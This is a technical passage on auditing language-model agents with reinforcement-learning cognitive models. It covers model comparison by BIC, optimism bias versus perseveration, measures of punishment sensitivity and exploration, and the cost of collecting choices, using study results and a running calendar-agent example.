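A hierarchical fit accounts for luck in the payouts because it predicts each choice from that run's own history. The remaining spread between runs may come from labels or wording that changed between runs, from an agent that settles on different strategies, or from a learning model whose errors matter more for some histories than for others.

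This remaining spread is usually small. In a task with four slot machines, Zhang and colleagues estimated a parameter for directed exploration. Its standard deviation was 0.85 between people, but 0.08 to 0.31 between runs of the same language model. In their two-machine task, however, the inverse temperature varied about as much between runs of DeepSeek-R1 as it did between people.

So a narrow confidence interval from 200 runs means less than one from 200 people. It shows that the auditor has measured this agent precisely with this prompt, and more runs would only narrow it further. An auditor who has used several cover stories can give the stories their own level in the hierarchy, grouping runs by story. The spread at that level shows how much the estimate depends on the story.

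### Choosing between candidate models

A fit finds the best values for one learning model. The auditor also has to ask whether another model would describe the choices better, and the likelihood alone can't answer this, because adding a parameter almost never makes the fit worse. A common correction is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln(N) − 2 × log-likelihood

Here k is the number of free parameters and N is the number of choices. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. With 96 choices, each extra parameter adds ln(96) ≈ 4.6 to the BIC, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than about 2.3 to lower the BIC overall.

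The comparison below uses the four choices from the calendar example to show how the penalty affects the learning model and three much simpler models. All of them give the first choice a probability of one half. "Repeat" makes the previous choice again with a fixed probability, whatever its outcome. "Win-stay, lose-shift" has a fixed probability of following its rule, which is to repeat the previous choice after a success and switch after a failure.

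| Candidate | Free parameters | Best log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | −2.77 | 5.55 |
| Repeat | 1 | −2.60 | 6.59 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | −2.60 | 6.59 |
| Two learning rates, β fixed at 4 | 2 | −1.78 | 6.34 |

The coin-flip model scores best. The data can't even distinguish an agent that ignores outcomes from one that reacts only to the latest outcome, since each rule correctly predicts two of the last three choices. Longer runs help because differences in log-likelihood grow roughly in proportion to the number of choices, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number.

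Differences in BIC can also be converted into probabilities. Schubert and colleagues gave each model a weight of exp(−BIC/2) and divided it by the sum of the weights. The model with two learning rates got an average probability of 0.93, and the model with one got 0.07. In a single run, those probabilities would correspond to a BIC gap of about 5. This result supports two learning rates over one, but the probabilities would add up to 1 even if both models fit badly, and a model with a tendency to repeat choices might have done better still.

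The other main method is to use each candidate model to predict choices it wasn't fitted to. The auditor fits each candidate to some of the runs and calculates the log-likelihood of the rest. It's best to hold out whole runs, because choices within a run depend on one another. Human data for this are often scarce, but an auditor can have the agent play again.

Zhang and colleagues used a fast approximation to this method, leaving out one run at a time. In the two-machine task, they started with a model containing only learned values and an inverse temperature, then added a term for directed exploration and another for repeating the last choice. For o3-mini with high reasoning effort, the typical probability that the cognitive model gave to an unseen choice rose from 70% to 75% and then to 80%, so the extra terms describe something real about how o3-mini plays. For GPT-4o-mini, the probability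 stayed at about 68%, so the terms added almost nothing.

Every comparison should include a simple model that only repeats earlier choices, because learners tend to repeat themselves and such a model can fit their choices well. Wilson and Collins retell a case in which this kind of model fitted a simulated learner's choices on a reversal task better than win-stay, lose-shift did, even though it doesn't use rewards and could never have produced the reversals. If an auditor's learning model doesn't fit better than the repetition model, its learning rate means little, and the sensible next step is to fit a model that both learns and repeats.

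The model should also include a term for a constant preference for one option. Wilson and Collins simulated learners that preferred the left-hand machine and fitted them with and without this term. Leaving it out made the estimates of both the learning rate and the inverse temperature much worse. This matters for language models because the three that Wang and colleagues tested almost always chose planet X first.

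### What the choices cost

All these fits use only the agent's choices and the outcomes that followed them. They don't use the language model's weights, internal activity or answer probabilities, so they work on closed commercial models. They are also fast. In *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, fitting a simple model to 200 choices took about 0.4 seconds by repeated search and about 1.4 seconds by Bayesian sampling. An auditor can fit ten candidate models to the same choices without calling the agent again.

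Collecting the choices costs more because each one takes at least one call to the language model. The main experiment by Schubert and colleagues had 50 runs of 96 choices, or 4,800 calls. Wang and colleagues tested every combination of three models, two reward schedules and four text-generation settings. Each of the 24 combinations had 200 runs of 100 choices, for a total of 480,000 calls.

Later calls cost more than early ones because the prompt has to repeat the whole history. Over a run of 96 choices, the agent reads 96 × 95 / 2 = 4,560 lines of past outcomes. Doubling the length of a run doubles the number of calls but roughly quadruples the number of these lines. Reasoning adds output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. In late 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the much smaller GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.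 The estimates below assume 150 tokens of instructions, 15 tokens per line of history and, when the model reasons, 500 tokens of output per choice. They also assume that one model makes all the calls in each design.

| Design | GPT-6 Astra, one-token answers | GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning | GPT-6 Luna, one-token answers | GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 calls | $42 | $161 | $0.42 | $1.61 |
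| 480,000 calls | about $4,300 | about $16,300 | $43 | $163 |

A deployed agent costs more to run than a bare bandit player. If its instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens, the smaller design needs another 48 million input tokens, which cost $480 on GPT-6 Astra. If the harness also keeps all earlier reasoning in the prompt, the history grows by 500 tokens per choice, which adds $1,140.

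Caching reduces these sums, because providers charge less for text that they have recently processed. OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal price for cached input on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic charges 2.5% of its normal price on Claude Fable 5.1. To get the discount, the auditor has to add new outcomes at the end of the prompt, so that everything before them stays the same. OpenAI also halves its prices for requests sent in batches. But the agent has to make each choice before the auditor can write the next prompt, so 50 runs of 96 choices would take 96 batches, one after another, with 50 calls in each.

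## Estimating optimism bias and sensitivity to punishment

Claude v1.3, a model from 2023, had a very large optimism bias. Over 50 runs of the casino task, Schubert and colleagues estimated an average α+ of 0.87 and an average α− of 0.10, a difference of 0.77. The published version of their paper names the model as Claude-1.2 and gives 0.86 and 0.08. People who played a matching game also learned more from wins than from losses, but the gap between their rates was smaller.

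With an α− of 0.1, the calendar agent becomes more likely to switch than to stay only after six failures in a row. By then the value of its usual tool has fallen from 0.9 to 0.48, but with Claude's α+ a single success would raise it to 0.93.

Intermittent failures would be a bigger problem. If a tool works on a fraction p of calls and the agent keeps using it, its value settles around the level where the average rise from successes equals the average fall from failures:

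p × α+ × (1 − V) = (1 − p) × α− × V, which gives V = p·α+ / (p·α+ + (1 − p)·α−)

When p is 0.2, the optimistic agent values the tool at 0.69. It would keep preferring this tool, which fails four times out of five, to one it expects to work half the time. An agent with equal learning rates would value the same tool at about 0.2 and abandon it.

Schubert and colleagues repeated the casino task with seven other models of that period and found the same bias in all of them: α+ was significantly higher than α− in Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2. For Claude, the bias persisted when they added a third and fourth machine to each casino, and when a losing visit cost money. Among the Llama 2 models, the bias was about 0.21 higher in those trained on human feedback, and lower in the larger ones. That comparison rests on only four models, so it's weak evidence about how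 training affects current ones.

### Outcomes of choices the agent didn't make

In the basic task, the agent sees only what the machine it chose paid. Schubert and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent could see, in half the casinos, what the other machine would have paid. They fitted one pair of learning rates for the chosen machine and another for the unchosen one. Claude again learned more from better-than-expected payouts than from worse-than-expected ones on the machine it had chosen, but this pattern reversed for the other machine.

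The two results can both be described as confirmation bias, meaning that Claude learned more from outcomes that supported the choice it had made. A model with two learning rates, one for confirming outcomes and one for disconfirming outcomes, described the choices better than the model with four. Hayes and colleagues also used confirmation-weighted rates in their bandit fits.

In another version, some lines of the history reported what a machine had paid when "someone else" played it. The asymmetry disappeared for these lines, where the best-fitting model used a single learning rate. The model still had two rates for Claude's own outcomes, with α+ at 0.35 and α− at 0.08.

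These results make it harder to call the bias a stable tendency of the model. Changing a few words in the history removed it, and even for Claude's own choices α+ was less than half its value in the first task. The payoffs and win rates also differed, so the wording may not explain that drop. The direction of the bias seems more stable than its size. An auditor could still report that the agent is disposed to overweight good outcomes, provided the report specifies that this happens when the history attributes the choice to the agent itself.

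The condition could matter in practice, for example when several agents share one log of tool errors. The calendar agent may then react differently to "you called this tool and it failed" and "another agent called this tool and it failed". The auditor should therefore copy the wording of the operator's log into the test.

### When optimism pays

Overweighting good news can earn a learner more reward. Schubert and colleagues cite simulations in which an optimistic learner does best when rewards are rare and a pessimistic one does best when they are common. The formula for the long-run value shows why. The table gives the average values that three learners would reach for a pair of machines if they sampled both often enough.

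| Machines pay on | Equal rates | α+ = 0.4, α− = 0.1 | α+ = 0.1, α− = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% of visits | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.31 and 0.50 | 0.03 and 0.06 |
| 80% and 90% of visits | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.94 and 0.97 | 0.50 and 0.69 |

When rewards are rare, optimism nearly doubles the gap between the machines' estimated values, from 0.10 to 0.19. Choices depend on this gap, so an optimistic agent picks the better machine more often at the same inverse temperature. Pessimism has the same effect when rewards are common. The estimates are wrong in both cases, but the agent is rewarded for its choices, not for the accuracy of its estimates.

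Schubert and colleagues tested the idea with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a network on many short learning tasks so that it acquires a way of learning that works across them. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on bandit tasks with random payout rates, then froze the weights and fitted the same cognitive models. The networks earned more than Claude or people. They learned more from good news than from bad news about their own choices, more from bad news about the option they had passed over, and equally from both when they had no control over the choice. Because such training should produce a near-optimal player, the researchers concluded that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks.

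I'm not sure the gap between values can be the whole explanation.

In Claude's main task, the unequal machines paid on 25% and 75% of visits. Equal learning rates would separate their values by 0.50, while Claude's fitted rates give values of 0.74 and 0.96, only 0.22 apart. By this argument, optimism should hurt performance there, but the trained networks looked optimistic on that task too.

A very good player may also look optimistic without being so. Once it has enough evidence that one machine is better, it should stay there through an occasional loss. A model with constant learning rates can describe this only by giving the player a low α−. Human data suggest that this can happen. In *Learning From Success or Failure?*, people appeared to learn more from good outcomes on a card-gambling task, but the bias disappeared when the fitted model let learning rates change over time. The evidence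 didn't favour either model, though, since constant rates fitted 55 participants better and changing rates fitted 54 better.

Schubert and colleagues leave open whether language models stay optimistic when optimism lowers their reward. This is the important case for the calendar operator, because an agent that stays optimistic about a tool that has stopped working may keep using it.

### Repetition that looks like optimism

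The main rival explanation is perseveration, which also keeps an agent at a machine after a loss. If the fitted model has no term for repetition, it can only capture this behaviour through the learning rates.

In an extreme case, an agent chooses between two tools that each work half the time, learns nothing, and repeats its previous call with probability 0.9. An analyst fits the model with two learning rates to the agent's second choice in many short runs, with both tools' values starting at 0.5 and β fixed at 5. After a success, the chosen tool leads by 0.5 × α+, and the model reproduces the 90% repetition if α+ is 0.88. After a failure, the chosen tool's value can only fall or stay the same, so the model can't predict more than a 50% chance of repeating. The closest fit sets α− to zero.

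The fit therefore gives an optimism bias of 0.88 for an agent that doesn't learn at all. The match with Claude's numbers is partly luck, because a different repetition rate or β would change α+. But the auditor could detect the mistake by comparing the fit's likelihood with that of another model. Over 100 such choices, the expected log-likelihood is about −51 for the model with two learning rates and about −33 for a model that only repeats.

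Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, found the same problem in agents that do learn. They simulated players with both learning rates at 0.5 and a tendency to repeat choices (perseveration). When the fitted model had no repetition term, these players appeared to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Conversely, simulated optimistic players appeared to perseverate when the fitted model allowed for repetition but not optimism.

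Claude can't have just repeated its earlier choices, since its choices improved over the run. But Schubert and colleagues compared only models without a repetition term, so some of the 0.77 may reflect perseveration. Their other findings don't rule this out. In Sugawara and Katahira's simulations, repetition also produced the reversed pattern for unchosen options. Repetition would probably also explain why the bias is missing for another player's choices, because the agent has no choice of its own to repeat on those visits. The results from the trained networks don't rule out perseveration either, because the researchers fitted those networks with the same models.

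### Separating the two

The usual remedy is a hybrid model that has two learning rates and a repetition term. It keeps a second number for each option, the choice trace C, which records how often the agent has chosen that option lately. After each choice, the traces change by this rule:

C ← C + τ(1 − C) for the chosen option, and C ← C + τ(0 − C) for the other

The probability of choosing A then depends on both values and traces:

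P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B)) − φ(C(A) − C(B))))

The parameter φ sets how strongly the agent tends to repeat past choices, and τ sets how quickly the influence of those choices fades. When τ is 1, only the last choice counts, but with a smaller τ, a habit can build up over many choices.

That detail can change the result. Sugawara and Katahira ran a web experiment with 143 people in each condition, and fitting the standard model showed an optimism bias. Adding a term for only the last choice reduced the bias, while adding a gradual trace of past choices removed it. They also reanalysed two published datasets from studies that had reported asymmetric learning, and the asymmetry remained in only one.

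Researchers still disagree about how much of the human bias is real. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (Palminteri and Lebreton, 2022) presents it as a general feature of learning across contexts and species. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that detected both asymmetric learning and gradual perseveration in people. *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2025) finds that some of the reported biases are fragile and others robust.

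Vidal-Perez and colleagues' most useful finding for an auditor is that the hybrid model doesn't fully solve the problem. For each of ten human experiments, they simulated players who learned symmetrically and repeated choices as much as the real participants seemed to, then fitted the hybrid model to the simulated data. The fits still showed a false bias in nearly every experiment. Part of the cause was the prior on φ, which pulled the estimate towards zero, so the remaining repetition was absorbed into the learning rates. Fitting without priors helped, but in one common design the false bias remained significant until each simulated player had made about 7,000 choices, compared with the usual 200 to 400 in human experiments.

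An auditor of a language model has an advantage here, because they can pool runs that plausibly share the same parameters, and about 73 runs of 96 choices give 7,000 choices. Schubert and colleagues fitted each run separately, with priors on the parameters, which is where one would expect the worst estimation problems.

With fewer choices, the auditor can measure the false bias and allow for it. Vidal-Perez and colleagues first fit a model with equal learning rates and a repetition term. They simulate many datasets from that fit, then apply the hybrid model to each to measure the bias it finds when none exists. The estimate from the real data has to exceed these simulated biases. By this test, five of the ten human experiments showed a significant difference between the learning rates. The combined data also supported a real bias of about 0.1.

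It can also help to use a task in which one machine always pays 0.5 and the other pays 0 or 1 with equal chances. Claude's fitted rates would give the risky machine an average value of 0.90, so a truly optimistic agent should strongly prefer it. In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, perseverating players preferred the safe machine. They consider the test impractical for people, whose bias is usually too small to produce a preference for the risky machine, but a bias of 0.77 should be easy to see. A taste for risk could produce the same choices, so the test works better as a check on the fit than as a replacement for it. Two other popular tests look for slow adaptation after a reversal and a strong preference between equally good machines, but neither separates optimism from perseveration, because perseveration causes both patterns.

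An auditor can also edit the history, which is hard to do with human volunteers. The auditor first sets both tools' scores to exactly 0.5 on every call before the last, so that the agent expects 0.5 from each, and then writes three versions of the history that differ only in the outcome of the last call: 1, 0.5 or 0. The choices are the same in all three, so any habit of repeating has the same effect on each. The table shows the calculated chance of repeating the last call for two agents, both with β at 5 and with only the last choice counting towards repetition.

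| Last outcome | Both rates 0.3, φ = 1.5 | α+ = 0.87, α− = 0.10, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 50% |
| 0 | 68% | 44% |

The two agents look identical after a success but differ after a neutral outcome, when the repeater stays with its tool even though it has nothing to learn. The auditor should compare the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), instead of the percentages. For the repeater, a success raises the log-odds by 0.75 and a failure lowers them by 0.75, so its learning is symmetric. For the optimist, a success raises them by 2.18 and a failure lowers them by 0.25.

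### Three meanings of sensitivity to punishment

An agent with a low α− is insensitive to punishment in one sense, but researchers also use "sensitivity to punishment" for other parameters, and the same agent can be insensitive by one parameter and sensitive by another.

In the model with two learning rates, sensitivity to punishment is α− in the rule V ← V + α−(r − V). *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* treats an α− larger than α+ as greater sensitivity to losses or missing rewards. This compares the two rates within one agent, so an agent with α+ = 0.9 and α− = 0.5 counts as optimistic even though it drops a failing tool faster than an agent with both rates at 0.1.

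Loss aversion concerns how bad an outcome is, before any learning takes place. The model converts each outcome x into a subjective value u:

u = x^k if x is zero or more, and u = −λ × |x|^k if x is negative

When λ is 2, losing a dollar counts twice as much as winning one. The exponent k sets how quickly the impact of each extra dollar shrinks as amounts grow. λ applies only to losses, so the original casino task, where the worst outcome is zero, can't measure it. An agent could easily have a low α− and a high λ, in which case it would weigh each loss heavily but change its expectations slowly in response.

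The card-sorting model has a punishment parameter p, which controls attention to possible rules. The agent divides its attention between colour, shape and number, and after an "incorrect" it updates the weight a on each rule:

a ← (1 − p) × a + p × s

Here s is zero for every rule that the rejected card matched, and it splits all the attention among the remaining rules in proportion to their current weights. Suppose an agent puts 0.8 on colour and 0.1 on each of the other two rules, picks a card that matches only by colour, and is told that the choice was wrong. With p at 0.5, the weight on colour falls to 0.4 and the others rise to 0.3. With p at 1, colour drops to zero. A parallel parameter, r, controls how far the weights move after correct answers.

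The parameters also have different ideal values. In card sorting, the feedback is always true, so one error disproves a rule and the best p is 1. With a slot machine that pays 75% of the time, an agent that gave up its expectation after each loss would keep leaving the better machine.

### Five models and 360 people

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the last two of these quantities in the same language models. They tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on three tasks, and 120 people also did each task.

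In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose among four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks pay more each time than the other two but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run. The Cambridge Gambling Task involves almost no learning. Players see ten boxes in two colours, guess which colour hides a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. The third task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The parameters in the table are averages.

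| Player | Loss aversion λ (Iowa) | Usual bet (Cambridge) | Punishment parameter p (card sorting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.10 | rises as the odds improve | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | below 50% | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.17 | above 60% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.19 | below 30% | over 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 1.49 | about 90% | over 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.87 | about 90% | over 0.99 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models generally react more strongly to bad outcomes than people do. All five had a significantly higher p, and all except GPT-4o had a significantly higher λ. The human values of λ varied widely, with a median of only 0.59. Claude and Gemini were well above that median but close to the human mean.

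The λ column is misleading on its own because people and models also differed in k, which averaged 0.32 for people and between 0.82 and 0.95 for the models. By the formula, a loss ten times the size of a gain weighs λ × 10^k times as much as the gain. That is about 2.3 times for a person with the average parameters, 6.4 for GPT-4o and 13 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o therefore reacts more strongly to a large penalty than people do, even though its λ is lower.

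The Iowa model's "learning rate" means nearly the opposite of α. It is the fraction of each deck's value that carries over from one round to the next, so a high number means slow forgetting. People averaged 0.71 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.98. After ten rounds, an outcome keeps 3% of its weight at the human value and 80% at DeepSeek's. Each new outcome is added to the deck's total instead of being averaged in, so a deck that usually pays gains value from frequent use. This builds a kind of repetition into the Iowa model, so some of the language models' apparent slow forgetting may be perseveration.

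The card-sorting result is less impressive than it looks. People scored close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a meaningful difference. The instructions also told every player that the rule would change and that error messages meant they should adjust. A high p may therefore partly reflect how well a model follows instructions, and the model may not react to errors the same way if an operator's system prompt contains no such advice.

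To check whether GPT-4o's behaviour depended on the prompt, Li and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, the scoring, the setting and the role it played. Its main patterns of choice mostly stayed the same. The researchers compared choices but not the fitted parameters, so it is still uncertain whether λ and p are stable.

### Ignoring bad news in one task and reacting to it in another

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest loss aversion in the Iowa task, which might suggest cautious betting, yet in the Cambridge task it bet about 90% of its points even when the odds were only six to four.

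The way points are earned in each task may explain the two results. In the Iowa task, large penalties are the main sign of a bad deck, so a player who weighs them heavily finds the good decks sooner. In the Cambridge task, the player knows the odds, and betting the maximum on the more likely colour gives the highest expected score. A player who only tried to maximise points would therefore look averse to losses in the Iowa task and indifferent to them in the Cambridge task. The fitted parameters would then describe what each task rewards more than a general attitude to punishment.

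The same reasoning helps reconcile the Iowa results with Claude's low α− in the casinos, although the models also differ, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out more than a year after Claude v1.3. A single loss on a slot machine that pays 75% of the time is weak evidence, and a good player mostly ignores it. A large penalty from a deck, or an "incorrect" in card sorting, is much stronger evidence. An agent that responds to how informative an outcome is would have a different "sensitivity to punishment" in each task, and a single score for the trait would hide those differences.

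In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), players chose among nine locations, where the more rewarding ones carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. Agents without an assigned personality had an average learning rate of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for people. A larger group of agents, whose prompts described their attitude to risk, then played in pairs. Other things being equal, people moved 0.36 of a step further towards safety after an attack than after a safe round, while these agents moved only 0.04 of a step further. The two results come from different groups of agents, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a high learning rate doesn't guarantee a visible reaction to a loss. The prompts may have fixed the agents' choices so firmly that one attack made little difference.

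All the agents in that study ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, and the fitted model had a single learning rate, so it can't measure optimism bias. In 2026, Wang and colleagues also fitted a single rate to somewhat newer models. An auditor will probably have to estimate the optimism bias of a calendar agent built on a current model from scratch. The fit should include a gradual repetition term, because memory made the 2026 models that Cao and colleagues tested more repetitive than people. For this agent, α− is the most relevant of the three measures of sensitivity to punishment, because a failed call scores zero and the tool may still work on the next call.

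## Estimating exploration

The learning rate α− determines how quickly a failing tool loses its value. Whether the calendar agent tries its second tool while the first still works, or goes back to a broken tool after someone has repaired it, depends instead on its exploration level. Describing that level takes at least two numbers, one for random exploration and one for directed exploration, because two agents can try the second tool equally often for different reasons. Neither number can be inferred from a score, as the CogBench results on the horizon task showed.

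### A bonus for uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues estimated both numbers with one choice rule. It gives each option k a score:

score(k) = Q(k) + φ·S(k) + ρ·(1 if k was the previous choice, otherwise 0)

P(k) = exp(β·score(k)) / (the sum of exp(β·score) over all options)

Q is the reward the agent expects, and S is its uncertainty about that expectation, measured as a standard deviation. The uncertainty bonus φ is the number of points of reward that one point of uncertainty is worth to the agent. A positive φ means directed exploration, and a negative φ means that the agent avoids options it knows little about. The repetition bonus ρ is what the agent would give up, in points, to repeat its last choice. The inverse temperature β measures random exploration in reverse, so a higher β means less of it. (The hybrid model for optimism bias used the letter φ for repetition. Here it stands only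 for the uncertainty bonus.)

The Rescorla-Wagner model doesn't track uncertainty, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a Kalman filter, a Bayesian learner that stores both Q and S for every option. After a reward r, it updates the chosen option:

κ = S² / (S² + σ²)

Q ← Q + κ(r − Q)

S² ← (1 − κ)·S²

Here σ² is the variance of a single machine's payouts. The gain κ acts as a learning rate, but it shrinks as the learner becomes more certain. In the simpler of the study's two tasks, Q starts at 0, S at 10, and σ² is 10. The first reward from a machine therefore has a κ of 100/110 = 0.91 and reduces S from 10 to 3.0. The second has a κ of 0.48 and reduces S to 2.2, and the third has a κ of 0.32 and reduces it to 1.8.

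Suppose machine B gave 4 points on its only play, and machine A then gave 6, 4 and 5. The learner's estimate is 4.84 points for A, with an uncertainty of 1.80, and 3.64 for B, with an uncertainty of 3.02. A's estimate is 1.2 points higher, but B's is less certain. The table shows how four agents would choose next.

| β | φ | ρ | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
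| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 4.84 | 3.64 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.84 | 3.64 | 47% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 8.43 | 9.67 | 62% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 10.43 | 9.67 | 42% |

With φ at 2, uncertainty adds 3.6 points to A and 6.0 to B, so B becomes the more likely choice. Lowering β to 0.1 also makes B more likely, but noise alone cannot raise its probability above one half. Fitting can distinguish these two agents because they differ on other choices. For example, if both machines had been played three times and B still looked 1.2 points worse, the bonuses would cancel. The agent with φ at 2 would then choose B only 38% of the time, while the noisy agent would choose it 47% of the time.

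The last row shows why the rule needs ρ. An agent that tends to repeat its choices keeps playing machines it already knows, so without a repetition term, the agent appears to dislike uncertainty. In Zhang and colleagues' harder task, dropping ρ from the rule lowered the estimate of φ for people from 0.88 to 0.16. Their ρ covers only the previous choice, so a habit that builds up over several choices could still lower the estimate of φ.

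### Three model families in two tasks

The study, revised in 2026, compares people with models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In the stationary task, each game has ten choices between two machines whose average payouts stay fixed. In this task, 45 people played 20 games each, and every model condition has 300 games. In the drifting task, 31 people made 300 choices among four machines whose average payouts kept changing, and every model condition has 15 runs. The fitted learner accounts for the drift, so its uncertainty about a machine grows while the agent does not choose it.

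The researchers varied how much the models reasoned. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 either to answer with only a number or to think out loud first. They compared low and high reasoning effort for o3-mini, and turned built-in thinking off or on for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons. The table gives the average estimates from the paper's appendix.

| Player | β, stationary | φ, stationary | β, drifting | φ, drifting |
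|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, bare answer | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.09 | −7.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −10.46 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.07 | −6.56 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.42 | 2.56 | 0.10 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, bare answer | 0.26 | −0.11 | 0.08 | −6.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.10 | −2.76 |
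| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.11 | −2.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3, bare answer | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.14 | −4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 0.09 | −3.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.14 | −2.46 |

In the stationary task, reasoning raised φ and β in all five comparisons, so the models did more directed and less random exploration. (The paper's frequent phrase "random exploration (β)" is easy to misread, because a higher β means less random exploration.) Reasoning brought directed exploration only roughly to human levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost matched the human average, GPT-4o-mini stayed well below it, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ended up about 1.7 standard deviations above it. Some of the similarity to humans may be imitation, because the prompt told every model that it was "a real human agent".

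The extra exploration didn't always help. In three of the five comparisons, reasoning increased regret, which is the number of points a player loses compared with always choosing the better machine. DeepSeek-V3 lost 10.9 points per game when it answered directly and 16.6 when it wrote out its reasoning first, while people lost 11.3. A game of ten choices leaves little time to use what a player learns by exploring. In games of 300 choices, models with more advanced reasoning did about as well as upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has tried less.

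In the drifting task, φ was negative for every model, with or without reasoning, so none came near the human level of directed exploration. Every model also had a lower β than people, meaning its choices were noisier. Reasoning moved φ towards zero in four of the five comparisons but seemed to make GPT-4o-mini worse, because its φ became more negative. However, the choice rule multiplies φ by β, so the product β·φ determines how much unfamiliarity shifts the odds of a choice. Thinking out loud halved GPT-4o-mini's β, and the product went from about −0.75 to −0.46. Measured by this product, reasoning weakened the avoidance of unfamiliar machines in all five comparisons, but no model came to prefer them.

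A model can get a negative φ without avoiding uncertainty, since UCB got a φ of about −10 in this task. UCB bases its uncertainty about each machine on how often it has tried it, so that uncertainty doesn't grow while a machine is neglected, as it does in the fitted learner. A language model that assumes the machines are fixed could get a negative φ for the same reason. The prompt didn't say explicitly that the averages would drift, and the models' preference for the machine with the best record typically peaked around the 50th choice, as UCB's did. People kept a steadier balance. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on still had almost the same regret as people, so a fitted φ far from the human value doesn't imply a poor score.

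An audit can need several exploration values for one model. At high effort, o3-mini has a φ of 2.56 in one task and −4.19 in the other. DeepSeek-V3's φ in the stationary task is −0.22 or 2.55, depending on the last sentence of the prompt. The task and the reasoning mode largely determine φ, so an auditor should report them with it. The report should also give the number of options, the run length, whether rewards drift, and the other terms in the fitted rule. It needs the reward units too, because β and ρ depend on them, although φ doesn't. Calendar tools break and get repaired, so a drifting task is closer to the operator's problem. The agent should perform that task in the reasoning mode the operator uses.

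Reasoning seems to help models more with using evidence than with collecting it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two skills with a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without reward, and then names the biased one. Across eight models from 2025, extended reasoning cut errors due to poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but errors due to poor sampling by only 3.0. Every language model made more errors due to poor sampling than people did. Too little thinking doesn't explain this, at least for gpt-oss-20b, which used more tokens on each sampling round than on the final answer. The best strategy in this game is to keep checking the button most likely to be biased, so a player can sample badly by exploring too widely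 as well as too little.

### Sampling temperature is a different quantity

It might seem that an operator could fix an agent that explores too little by raising its sampling temperature T. The language model gives every possible next token a number z, and the software picks a token with probability

P(token i) = exp(z(i)/T) / (the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)

This has the same form as the choice rule with β = 1/T, but T divides the network's token logits, while β multiplies the fitted learner's scores for the options.

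Temperature T and the fitted β are directly related in a simple case. If the agent answers with a single token, and the gap in z between "A" and "B" is exactly β times the gap in their scores, then doubling T halves the fitted β. It leaves φ and ρ unchanged because T divides the whole score. A higher temperature can therefore add random exploration, but it doesn't change a φ of zero.

Raising the temperature often adds little randomness to an agent's choices. If the gap in z is 10, the agent picks its preferred option 99.995% of the time at T = 1 and 99.3% at T = 2. When a model reasons first, much of the added randomness may affect only the wording of its reasoning, and different reasoning can still lead to the same choice. Zhang and colleagues tried low, default and high temperatures on their three basic models and found no systematic change in any fitted parameter. Wang and colleagues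 likewise concluded that temperature mainly changes how behaviour looks, not the strategy behind it. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that in an open-ended game of combining elements, higher temperatures led models to try more new combinations, most of which failed.

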